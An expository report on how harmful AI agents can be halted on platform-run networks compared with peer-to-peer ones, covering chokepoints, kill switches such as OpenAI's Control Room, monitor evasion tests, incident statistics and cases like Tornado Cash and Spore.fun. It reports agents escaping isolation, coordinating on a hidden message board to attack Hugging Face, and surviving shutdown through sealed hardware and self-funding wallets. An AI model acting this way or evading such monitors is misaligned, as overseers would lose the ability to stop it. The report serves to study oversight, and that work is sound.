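# Decentralized agent networks and the loss of points where harmful agent activity can be halted

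## Agent networks and what it takes to halt one

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act through tools, accounts and messages. Agents have begun to deal with other agents. They can do this through a platform run by an identifiable company, or directly over a peer-to-peer network with no operator. People who worry about harmful agents argue that platforms give society points where it can cut one off, and that peer-to-peer networks would remove those points. Defenders of peer-to-peer networks reply that such points concentrate power in whoever controls them, take everything down when they fail, and can be taken over by people who would misuse them.

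Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take a cautious position in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They would keep dealings between agents inside a controlled environment, separate from the open internet and real financial systems. Raskar and Gorskikh (2026), writing for Project NANDA, an open research effort that began at MIT, want any agent to be able to find, hire and pay any other without asking permission. In *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI*, they compare today's closed agent stores to AOL, the 1990s online service whose subscribers stayed within one company's directory. Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of how far the ability to stop an agent depends on having an operator in the middle.

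### Five services, followed through one order

Gorskikh defines an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop. The agent receives a goal, then chooses an action, calls a tool and looks at the result, repeating these steps until the task is done. The model itself only produces output. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that to send an email, a model emits a request, and nothing happens until the surrounding program, which has access to the mail account, carries it out. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it, whatever the model produces.

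Suppose that John asks his agent to order a birthday cake from Moon Bakery, which has its own agent to take orders. (*Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors*, a draft internet specification by Raskar, Sharaf and Chari (2026), uses John and Moon Bakery as examples; the cake is added here.) John's agent needs discovery, which means learning that the bakery has an agent and where that agent takes messages. It also needs identity, a way to check that the agent at that address acts for the bakery, usually through a cryptographic key whose signature nobody else can forge. Message transport carries the order, any questions and the confirmation. Both agents need computing, because the model and its program have to run on some machine. John's agent also needs a way to pay the bakery.

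Who supplies these services depends on the network.

| Service | Platform-mediated network | Peer-to-peer network |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The platform's directory lists the bakery | Members' machines pass the query along until one of them knows the address |
| Identity | An account with the platform | A key pair that the agent generates for itself |
| Message transport | The platform's servers relay each message | The two machines connect directly and encrypt what they send |
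| Computing | The platform's data centre | John's own computer, or capacity he rents from strangers |
| Payment | A card or balance on file with the platform | Cryptocurrency from a wallet whose keys the agent holds |

If the bakery's agent is a fraud that takes the money and delivers no cakes, the platform's operator can delete its listing, close its account, drop its messages, switch off its machine or freeze its balance. The operator can do this because it controls five chokepoints, which are places where much activity must pass and can be stopped by whoever controls them. On the peer-to-peer network, John can refuse to deal with the agent, and everyone else can do the same individually.

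The computing row also depends on John having a model he can run at home. In practice, that means an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A closed model such as Claude or Gemini stays on servers that its developer controls or licenses, so an agent that calls one still depends on that developer, even if it is otherwise decentralized.

Few real arrangements are fully centralized or fully decentralized. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, treat decentralization as a separate spectrum at each of several layers, from the model to the ownership of the agent's assets, so an agent can be more decentralized at one layer than at another. In the draft by Raskar and colleagues, for example, the bakery owns its domain name, a hosting company publishes the description of its agent, a cloud provider runs the agent, and a registry records the link between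 the name and the description. Each of the four parties controls one part of the arrangement, and none can see or stop all of it.

### Where the current protocols stand

A protocol is a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. Four come up constantly in discussions of agent networks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data but does not handle contact between agents. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, reports that an organization can use its own login system to control which MCP servers its people and agents may use. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, handles contact between agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A2A is open to anyone,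 but it is currently near the platform end of the range. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the standard reached its first stable version in March 2026, is supported by more than 150 organizations, and is built into the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

The other two aim for decentralization. Under the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), users hold the keys to their agents' identities. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, compare the system to email, where each provider runs its own accounts centrally and all providers interconnect. Chang (2026), in *AWiki*, presented a working service on this federated pattern, with encrypted messages between agents at different domains. NANDA began as a plan for a switchboard connecting all agent directories. Its July 2026 draft instead describes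 a smaller system, a registry that takes an identity such as an email address and returns the matching agent's card. This design has no single global registry, and publishers don't need to own a domain.

Neither ANP nor NANDA is strictly peer-to-peer. ANP finds agents through a directory at a known domain or through search services that crawl and index them. If most agents came to rely on one search service, it would be a chokepoint even if its builders didn't intend it to be. In NANDA's design, a message first goes to a message box, which someone has to run. The box checks the sender, filters spam and holds the message until the agent is ready.

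Open rules also do not guarantee many hosts. Anyone may set up an MCP server, but the many people who do tend to rent machines from the same firms. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report by the scanning company Censys, found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. Two Amazon networks carried 22.4 percent of them. The eight largest networks, which belong to seven companies, carried about 41 percent by the report's counts, though its text rounds this up to "roughly half". These shares cover only services exposed to the internet at the time of the scan, and Censys' total had passed 21,000 by early May.

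Popularity is even more concentrated. In O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* (2025), ten of 2,874 servers held 45.7 percent of the stars developers had given on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. This is limited evidence of a chokepoint, because stars measure attention more than use, and when people download and run a popular program themselves, its author has little power to switch it off. Only three of the ten servers depended on a single cloud service that users could not run on their own machines.

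### Domain names and registrars

Several of these designs rely on domain names. The Domain Name System turns a name such as moon-bakery.example into the numerical address of a machine. A registrar is a company that sells the right to use a name, and a registry operator (separate from NANDA's registries of agents) keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com. Either can suspend a name, and programs that look it up then get no usable answer. The machine keeps running and still responds at its numerical address, and its owner can buy another name. Of the MCP services Censys found, it could reach 61.5 percent by numerical address alone, so suspending their names would have hidden them only from clients that had only the name.

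Some agents would lose more than an address, because their identity also depends on the domain. Chang's own agent has an ANP identifier that begins with "did:wba:awiki.ai", and other agents verify it against a document on the web server at that domain. If awiki.ai went offline, the agent would lose both its address and its means of proving its identity. Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* describes another framework that bases identity on DNS. A design that gives users control of their keys can therefore still leave a registrar with one of the more effective ways to halt an agent.

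### The six stages of a halt

Halting a harmful activity means stopping it and keeping it from resuming. This is separate from punishing whoever is responsible, and either can happen without the other. Hu and Rong list four things that governance by rules assumes: someone identifiable to address, a way to detect violations, a body with jurisdiction, and an addressee whose compliance actually changes what the system does. Perez, a legal scholar, asks what can technically be interrupted, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Combined and put in order, the two lists give six stages. Somebody must notice the harm, identify the agent, locate where it runs, have authority to act, act, and keep it stopped.

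Noticing the fraudulent bakery depends on complaints. One customer whose cake never arrives may blame the post. A platform that sees forty such orders can spot the pattern, but on a network of direct encrypted messages, the forty customers would have to find one another. Other harms build up from small steps that each look sensible. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened, which is encouraging where someone is in a position to run the monitor.

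Identifying the agent means tying the harm to a particular key or account, and preferably to a person. Some privacy advice makes this harder. Chang and colleagues recommend that users keep a main identity for lasting relationships and separate ones for activities such as shopping and food delivery. This protects customers from profiling, but it also lets a dishonest seller switch names. Locating the agent is a further step, since an identity need not reveal the machine the agent runs on. The registry record in the NANDA draft points to the bakery's card, which a hosting company publishes, but omits the address of the computer where the agent runs. Raskar predicts that agents will migrate between hosts in milliseconds, which would make any known location out of date almost at once.

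Authority includes both the legal right to order a stop and the means of proving that right to the system. An agent that accepts weak proof can obey someone who has no such right. In a documented case that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Halting an agent is often as simple as closing an account, cutting a connection or withdrawing a credential. Open protocols tend to use revocation, which means withdrawing an agent's key, credential or listing so that others refuse to deal with it. Its effectiveness depends on how reliably those others check. Raskar and colleagues insist that a revoked entry must not stay usable merely because someone's saved copy has yet to expire, and they want clients to consult a revocation address before connecting. Even then,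 the agent keeps running and can still deal with anyone who skips the check.

A halt that takes little effort often doesn't last. A fraudulent agent can return the same afternoon with a new key, another server and a new name, such as Sun Bakery. A platform operator can require a verified identity or a deposit before readmitting anyone, which slows the agent's return but doesn't rule it out.

The stages need not come in this order, and a defender can sometimes skip one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anyone under attack can block access to their own systems in this way without a platform's involvement or anyone's permission,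 but this doesn't stop the agents from acting elsewhere. Until someone had identified the agents, nobody outside OpenAI could have ended the activity at its source.

Perez also offers a rough measure of how often halts fail, and at which stage. Of 1,213 incidents of AI harm in a public database, about 80 percent involved no stop at all. Where a stop had been possible but absent, harms such as deepfakes and fraud mostly involved someone who could have intervened but lacked clear authority to do so. For physical harms and agentic systems, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to intervene. Two language models classified the incidents, and the database probably misses harms that someone stopped early and quietly, so the 80 percent is better treated as a sign of the problem than as a rate.

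### One agent, a group, or a whole class

The fraudulent bakery is a single agent, and stopping it means going through the six stages once. Other harms come from several agents working together. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that assembles a financial report by sending a second agent to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend. None of them could do the whole job alone. If the job were harmful, removing the third agent would achieve little, because the first could hire a replacement within seconds. Halting the job would mean stopping the agents from coordinating, either by cutting the channel they share or by removing the agent that directs the others, and that requires a view of which agents are messaging each other. Tomašev and colleagues concede that central oversight of large agent networks may not be possible.

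The Hugging Face incident was similar. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Closing the board might have been more useful than switching off any one agent, although agents that have built one channel may build another.

The broadest kind of halt stops every agent that shares a model, a piece of software or a flaw. One happened almost by accident on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any agent that depended on them lost its model, wherever it ran and whatever it was doing, and full access did not return until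 July 1. Nobody had to list the agents or find the machines they ran on, because a single company controlled access to the models. The halt also cut off many people who had done nothing wrong, as halts this wide usually do.

No developer can withdraw an open-weight model in the same way. Hu and Rong note that other people circulate altered versions within days of a release, and the original developer cannot recall either these or the unaltered copies. Halting agents that run on such models would require repeating the six stages for each machine that holds a copy, or finding something else that all of them still depend on.

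## How a platform stops an agent, and the safety case for keeping that power

Suppose one platform lists the fraudulent bakery's agent, relays its messages and runs it. A full halt has seven steps: an alert, a review, suspension of the agent's keys, removal from the directory, termination of running copies, notice to others, and a decision about whether the agent may return. Companies publish only fragments of how they do this. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI and found none that fully explained how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI and concern its own research systems, which it develops, hosts and uses itself. A platform with outside customers rarely has that much control.

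### From alert to return

A platform that hosts the bakery might be alerted by a run of refund requests. OpenAI can also inspect a model's internal activity, because it runs the models itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that check this activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The investigators use more computing and examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorized access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the monitored models' computing use.

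For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, up to an hour can pass between the first sign and the pause. For agents that work on long tasks, a monitor pauses the session, and OpenAI leaves it to the user to review what happened and decide whether the work continues. This suits an honest user whose agent has gone astray, but the owner of the fraudulent bakery would let the agent continue.

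Suspending keys early makes sense because an agent without working credentials can do little damage while staff carry out the remaining steps. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Halting an account also stops every honest agent on it. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can only be true of credentials that the product manages, so if the bakery's agent holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, it would still have them after the halt.

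Removing the bakery from the directory hides it from new customers but leaves its agent running. European law already applies a similar measure to web pages. In a case Perez describes, a Spanish citizen complained that Google still showed a twelve-year-old newspaper notice about him. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that search engines must, under certain conditions, remove such links from searches for a person's name. The notice could stay online, where anyone who had its address could still read it. Customers who have saved the bakery's address could likewise keep ordering cakes, so the platform would also have to stop relaying the bakery's messages.

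To terminate running copies of a model, the platform has to cut off their output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that does this for research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. A monitor sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. Whenever a job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as terminated. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, arises because permissions are cached briefly. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service returns. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, on a similar idea for data-centre chips,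 which would stop working unless they received an authorizing message every minute.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company says its public services are more centralized and already have their own way to take a model offline. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or monitor has decided to act.

An earlier stop, during an incident on September 20, 2026, took far longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have kept it off the internet. Monitors raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and a staff member acknowledged it within another three minutes. An automatic stop should then have ended the training run, but it failed, and staff shut the run down manually roughly two and a half hours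 after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they exceeded it by about two hours.

Stopping something abruptly can also cause harm. Perez recounts that in 2013, firefighters attending a fire on an oil train parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, followed railway instructions and shut down its locomotive. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing forty-seven people. The stakes are lower for the bakery, but a platform that shuts down the bakery's agent still has to deal with customers who have paid for cakes they won't receive. It would need to freeze the money before terminating the agent and keep the records that show whom to refund.

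The platform can then warn customers, payment companies and other platforms. OpenAI published a report on the September incident five days after it happened. A public report helps other developers look for the same weakness, but it would come too late to stop a fraud from resuming on another platform the same afternoon. To prevent that, platforms would need to warn each other quickly and recognize when an applicant is an agent that another platform has just removed.

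After the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number were still waiting for stronger isolation. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved. Aviation also makes a return to service depend on meeting safety conditions, but an outside regulator decides whether they have been met. The Boeing 737 MAX could return only after its manufacturer and operators had completed specified corrections, and no date was set in advance.

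### The argument for keeping the power

The safety case for platforms rests on four premises:

1. Agents can do harm faster than courts and agencies can order them to stop.
2. Most agent traffic passes through a small number of operators.
3. Those operators can see harmful activity and act against it.
4. Open networks have no operator in that position.

If all four hold, moving agents onto open networks would remove the means of stopping them that works soonest.

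The claim about speed is well supported where the harm is fast. Perez finds that courts and agencies mostly order stops after an incident, and that they are least equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. Even aviation regulators, whose stopping powers are unusually strong, needed days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash, in March 2019. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 avoids the courts by requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images after a valid request, but it gives them up to 48 hours, and copies can spread widely in that time.

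AI regulators are no faster. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools to watch agents and intervene. The EU has also postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Kill-switch bills in the US Congress might shorten the wait for an official order, but somebody would still have to notice the harm, collect evidence and decide whether to issue the order.

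But many harms are slow, and the argument from speed has little bearing on them. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, influenced bail and sentencing decisions in American courts for years while its inaccuracy and racial skew were the subject of research and litigation. Judges had time to halt its use and did not. An operator who could shut it off in 35 seconds would have helped only if they were willing to do so.

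The number of operators that traffic passes through depends on the service. Closed models are the most concentrated, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed. Hosting is less concentrated, where the eight largest networks carried about two-fifths of the MCP services that Censys found. Even a service with few operators can run on many machines. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and may only require unplugging a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible. Large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers build to survive the loss of any one part, and Stan notes that the company behind a model may not control all of them. Vermeer still thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

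Builders of open networks hope to reduce concentration. The premise describes today's market, so it supports letting existing operators keep their ability to act, but it does not establish that society should preserve the concentration. That depends on whether the benefit of a quick stop outweighs the drawbacks of having so few companies in charge.

### Noticing harm and tracing its source

How much an operator can see depends on the service it provides. A company that runs the model can examine its reasoning and internal activity. One that only relays messages can see which agents write to each other and perhaps what they write, unless they encrypt it. A directory's operator may see little more than the description an agent's owner supplied. The claim that operators can see harmful activity is therefore strongest for model hosts and weakest for directories.

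OpenAI was in the strongest position of all to notice the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, because it ran all of the roughly 1,200 agents involved on its own systems, but it failed to notice in time. The victim stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it. OpenAI could have monitored the agents, but it says its monitoring had until then concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

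Axios reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI redesigned its monitoring after the breach, so the new system would be expected to catch the same incident again. Anthropic has published less encouraging results. In tests connected with its model Claude Opus 4.6, it ran forty simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitors caught only eight every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The simulated attacks were designed to be difficult, so the results do not give a detection rate for ordinary frauds, but agents that try to avoid detection are among those a platform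 would most need to stop.

Agent identifiers are meant to shorten delays like the four days that attribution took in July. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors propose attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a particular conversation with a chatbot, much as a registration number identifies a particular aircraft. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. An investigator could find out whom to question after an incident, and a person facing a malfunctioning system could find out whom to contact to have it shut down. Chan and his co-authors think identifiers are most worthwhile for AI systems that can have large effects, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

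In the bakery's case, an identifier linked to a verified owner would let a second platform recognize the business that the first had removed. It would help less against agents like those in July, since an agent that has escaped its developer's controls may not carry its identifier. Websites, banks and other agents could respond by refusing any agent without one. That would make identifiers more useful, but it would also give their issuers a new chokepoint, and others may be able to follow everything that honest users' agents do. An issuer need not run a platform, so if identifiers worked well on an open network, they would provide part of what only an operator can provide, according to the safety case.

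### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Operators who know an agent is causing harm may still not stop it. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because shutting down a system disrupts their operations and weakens their competitive position. Their legal right to use one may also be unsettled. When LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from copying data from its site with automated tools, hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court upheld the injunction twice. LinkedIn eventually won, according to Perez, but more than five years after the dispute began. Platforms that block agents may face similar legal arguments.

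Perez's study of past incidents is the broadest evidence of what happens in practice. He used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. It contained 1,480 entries dating back to 2003. He developed his categories on 80 of them and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They labeled each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

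The models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in about 80 percent of cases, and their answers about feasibility matched in about 60 percent. Perez settled the differences by a procedure he had fixed before applying it to the full set, and decided the hard cases himself. He also rechecked 24 cases where the answers matched, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

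There was no stop in 972 incidents (80 percent), including some in which a company withdrew its system only after the harm was over. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
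| An automatic technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The first and fourth rows total 110, so companies using their own powers made nearly half of all stops. This supports the view that society depends on them. But platforms and cloud providers, the operators that the safety case is mainly about, stopped fewer than 3 percent of the 1,213 harms. Courts and agencies, though slow, stopped 99 harms.

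Perez also asked what was missing when no stop occurred. All of the incidents could have been stopped in principle. In 340 of the 972, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the remaining 632, nobody had both the means and the authority. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126. An operator cannot make up for a missing technical cutoff, but it can sometimes make up for missing authority, because its terms of service may allow it to drop a customer without a court order.

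Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was less often legal when systems were more autonomous. It was legal in 87 percent of cases involving non-agent tools, 58 percent of those involving systems that assist a human decision, and 14 percent of those involving agents. The figure for agents rests on only 35 incidents. In 30 of them the missing element was technical. Most of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots, and six were software agents of the kind that would trade on an agent network.

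Autonomous systems were nonetheless stopped more often, in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 23 percent for assistive systems and 18 percent for the rest. The odds of a stop were about three times as high for agents as for non-agentic tools when the type of harm was held constant. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because such machines pose greater risks. Only two of the 1,213 cases involved a system that resisted being stopped, one of them a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022.

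The database tends to miss harms that someone stopped quietly, and these figures have other weaknesses as a guide to agent networks. The two models agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it, and the breakdown of missing elements by autonomy was exploratory. Perez also classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is that such content is hard to screen in advance would move many of the 506 into the technical column. The finding that most harms were never stopped is more reliable, since resolving the contested cases the other way would raise that share to about 86 percent.

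### Networks without an operator

The last premise, that open networks have no operator in this position, is true by definition of a strictly peer-to-peer network. Nobody on it can read all the messages, suspend every key or switch off every copy of an agent. Nobody has an obvious reason to pay for monitoring either, and it could be expensive, since OpenAI estimates that it takes 20 percent extra computing.

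The safety case also depends on nobody else being able to stop a harmful agent in time. Targets can defend themselves, as Hugging Face did, and a bank or cloud host could block the part of an agent's activity that passes through its own systems. But an agent attempting fraud can try another bank if the first one blocks it. The safety lost in an open network therefore depends on which of the platform's seven steps its members, and the companies they still rely on, can carry out themselves.

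## What a peer-to-peer design takes away

Suppose the fraudulent bakery moves its agent to a strictly peer-to-peer network. It still needs the same five services, but now gets them from other members, rented hardware and cryptography. Each substitute weakens particular stages of a halt.

### Discovery, identity and messages

Discovery usually relies on a distributed directory. Every member's machine stores a small part of the directory, and several machines keep a copy of each entry. Any member can delete the bakery's entry from their own machine, but the other copies remain and the bakery can publish a fresh one. Removing a listing therefore requires many strangers to cooperate, whereas a platform's staff can do it with a single command. Fraud is also harder to notice because nobody has the full directory, which might reveal a seller that keeps returning under new names.

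The bakery's agent generated its own key. John can use that key to check that today's message comes from the same party as yesterday's, but not to learn who that party is. Hu and Rong describe arrangements ranging from accounts tied to a verified person, to wallet addresses that investigators can trace without necessarily reaching anyone, to agents with no traceable person behind them. Courts have tried sending legal papers to an unknown person's cryptocurrency wallet as a digital token. This may notify the person, but the court still doesn't know whom to fine or arrest. It is also harder to keep an agent stopped, because it can return under a new key for free and no operator can demand a deposit first.

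When encrypted messages travel directly between two machines, nobody in between can read or drop them, which mainly makes harmful activity harder to notice. A direct connection does help investigators in one way, because it reveals the other machine's IP address to John's machine. Some networks hide that address by passing messages through other members, who see only encrypted text and cannot tell a fraud from an ordinary cake order.

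### Computing and payment

As Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) note in *Trustless Autonomy*, the company behind a closed model can ban an account and instantly halt the agent using it. The company can't do this if the agent runs on an open-weight model on a home computer. The owner can still switch the computer off, but anyone else has to find it first.

The agent can also run on rented capacity. Networks such as Akash and io.net let people rent out spare processors for cryptocurrency, and software matches them with renters without a contract between the two. A host who discovers the fraud can evict the agent, but the agent's owner can then rent from someone else, perhaps in another country. This weakens the authority stage as well as the halt, since an order from one country's court may not bind a host in another. Hu and Rong compare this to Bitcoin mining, which moved abroad after China banned it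 in 2021.

Some of these hosts cannot inspect what they are running because it runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make chips with this feature. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the code inside, which anyone can compare with the fingerprint of the published program to confirm that nobody has changed it. This process is called remote attestation.

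Cloud customers originally wanted this technology to keep their data private from the cloud company, but it can also lock out the person who deploys an agent. Nous Research, an AI developer, demonstrated this with TEE_HEE, an agent on the social network X. The researchers put control of its X account and the key to its cryptocurrency wallet inside the sealed environment to prove that no human was writing its posts.

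If the bakery's agent ran this way, its host could not read its messages, edit its instructions or take its wallet key to refund customers. The host could still unplug the machine, because sealing protects a program from inspection and tampering but does not keep it running. However, the host may not know which sealed program is harmful, and another copy may be running elsewhere. Unplugging the only copy can also strand its money if no one else has the key. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) lists methods for preserving an agent's keys among the technologies that would let it survive such a loss.

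The seal also depends on who can physically reach the chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that attestation from a cloud company amounts to an assurance that the chip is in the company's guarded building, not in a laboratory where someone is extracting its secrets. A stranger's spare machine offers no such assurance. The seal is therefore most reliable in a data centre, where an identifiable operator can turn off the power.

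The agent holds the key to its own wallet, so no bank can freeze its balance or reverse its payments. However, anyone can see transfers on a public blockchain, which can make suspicious payments easier to notice than they would be inside a private payment company. Agents that earn their own money also depend less on their owners. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that an agent's revenue must cover its operating costs for it to support itself, and that it can use any surplus to pay for copies of itself. Some services that run models already accept cryptocurrency. The owner of a self-supporting agent could not stop it by cutting off funding, although customers could still stop buying from it.

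### Nobody to address, or nobody who can act

Hu and Rong group these losses into two gaps. An accountability gap exists when no identifiable person or organization can be held responsible for the system. An incapacitation gap exists when the responsible party is known but cannot change or stop the system. In the six stages of a halt, the accountability gap is a failure to identify anyone. The incapacitation gap appears later, when the authorities have identified the right person and can legally give them orders, but the orders have no effect.

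Either gap can occur alone. If someone deploys the bakery's agent anonymously on one rented machine, there is nobody to sue, but the host can stop the fraud by switching the machine off. Hu and Rong argue that legal reforms tend to close only the accountability gap. They discuss a proposal for an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that humans own and AI agents operate. Victims could sue the owners, but the owners might have no way to stop the agents they were blamed for.

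Their main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that has nothing to do with AI. A mixer pools cryptocurrency from many people and lets each of them withdraw to a new address, which hides where the money came from. Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts, which are programs that all the computers maintaining a blockchain run and check. Nobody can edit or delete its core contracts. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the mixer continued to work.

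Sanctions had much more effect than the prison sentence. The US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash in August 2022 and withdrew the measure in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that such code was not property the government could block. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, examined every deposit and withdrawal in Tornado Cash's 19 pools on the Ethereum blockchain and found that deposits fell by 90% within two months of the sanctions, although the code had not changed. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found a similar sharp and lasting fall across three blockchains combined, followed by a partial recovery once the sanctions ended.

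The Treasury had no control over the contracts, but the companies and people around them could comply with its sanctions. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) reports that many of the participants who choose which transactions go into the next block of Ethereum's ledger avoided Tornado Cash, while those who approve the finished blocks seemed unconcerned. A transaction could still get through if someone outside US jurisdiction was willing to include it, but the added difficulty made the service less attractive.

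The sanctions also did not stop much of the harm. People laundering stolen money were already breaking the law, so they had less reason than others to stay away. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* reports that by 2025, nearly half of all mixer activity took place on secondary networks built on top of Ethereum, up from almost none before the sanctions. Some of this may be displacement, where activity moves elsewhere after a service is shut, though these networks were also attracting ordinary users at the time.

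Tornado Cash is heavily used again. According to TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover*, its share of all mixing fell from nearly 59 percent just before the sanctions to about 16 percent after them, then rose to more than 40 percent by late 2025. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) reports that it received 968 deposits worth about $57 million on July 23, 2026, its busiest day of the year up to then. About $44 million of this came from one attacker moving funds stolen from the trading service Drift.

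Hu and Rong are right that convicting a founder may not stop the code, but a state that cannot switch a system off may still be able to deprive it of most of its users. An AI agent could be more vulnerable to losing users than Tornado Cash is, because an agent has to keep paying for computing, while smart contracts can sit unused for years at no cost.

### Spore.fun

Hu and Rong's main AI example is Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network launched in December 2024. Phala rents out computing inside trusted execution environments. Each Spore.fun agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X, and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If it failed to do so within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy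 itself. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations.

Hu and Rong wrote in May 2026 that even the people who deployed these agents could not inspect them, seize their funds or terminate them. This conflicts with their earlier paper, *Spore in the Wild* (2025), for which they followed the project for four months and interviewed two of its core developers. They reported then that the developers had a kill switch that could terminate any agent at will. X could also suspend the agents' accounts, which were their main way of finding buyers. The developers also rewrote the token launch procedure after automated traders wiped out a generation of agents by buying up each new token at launch.

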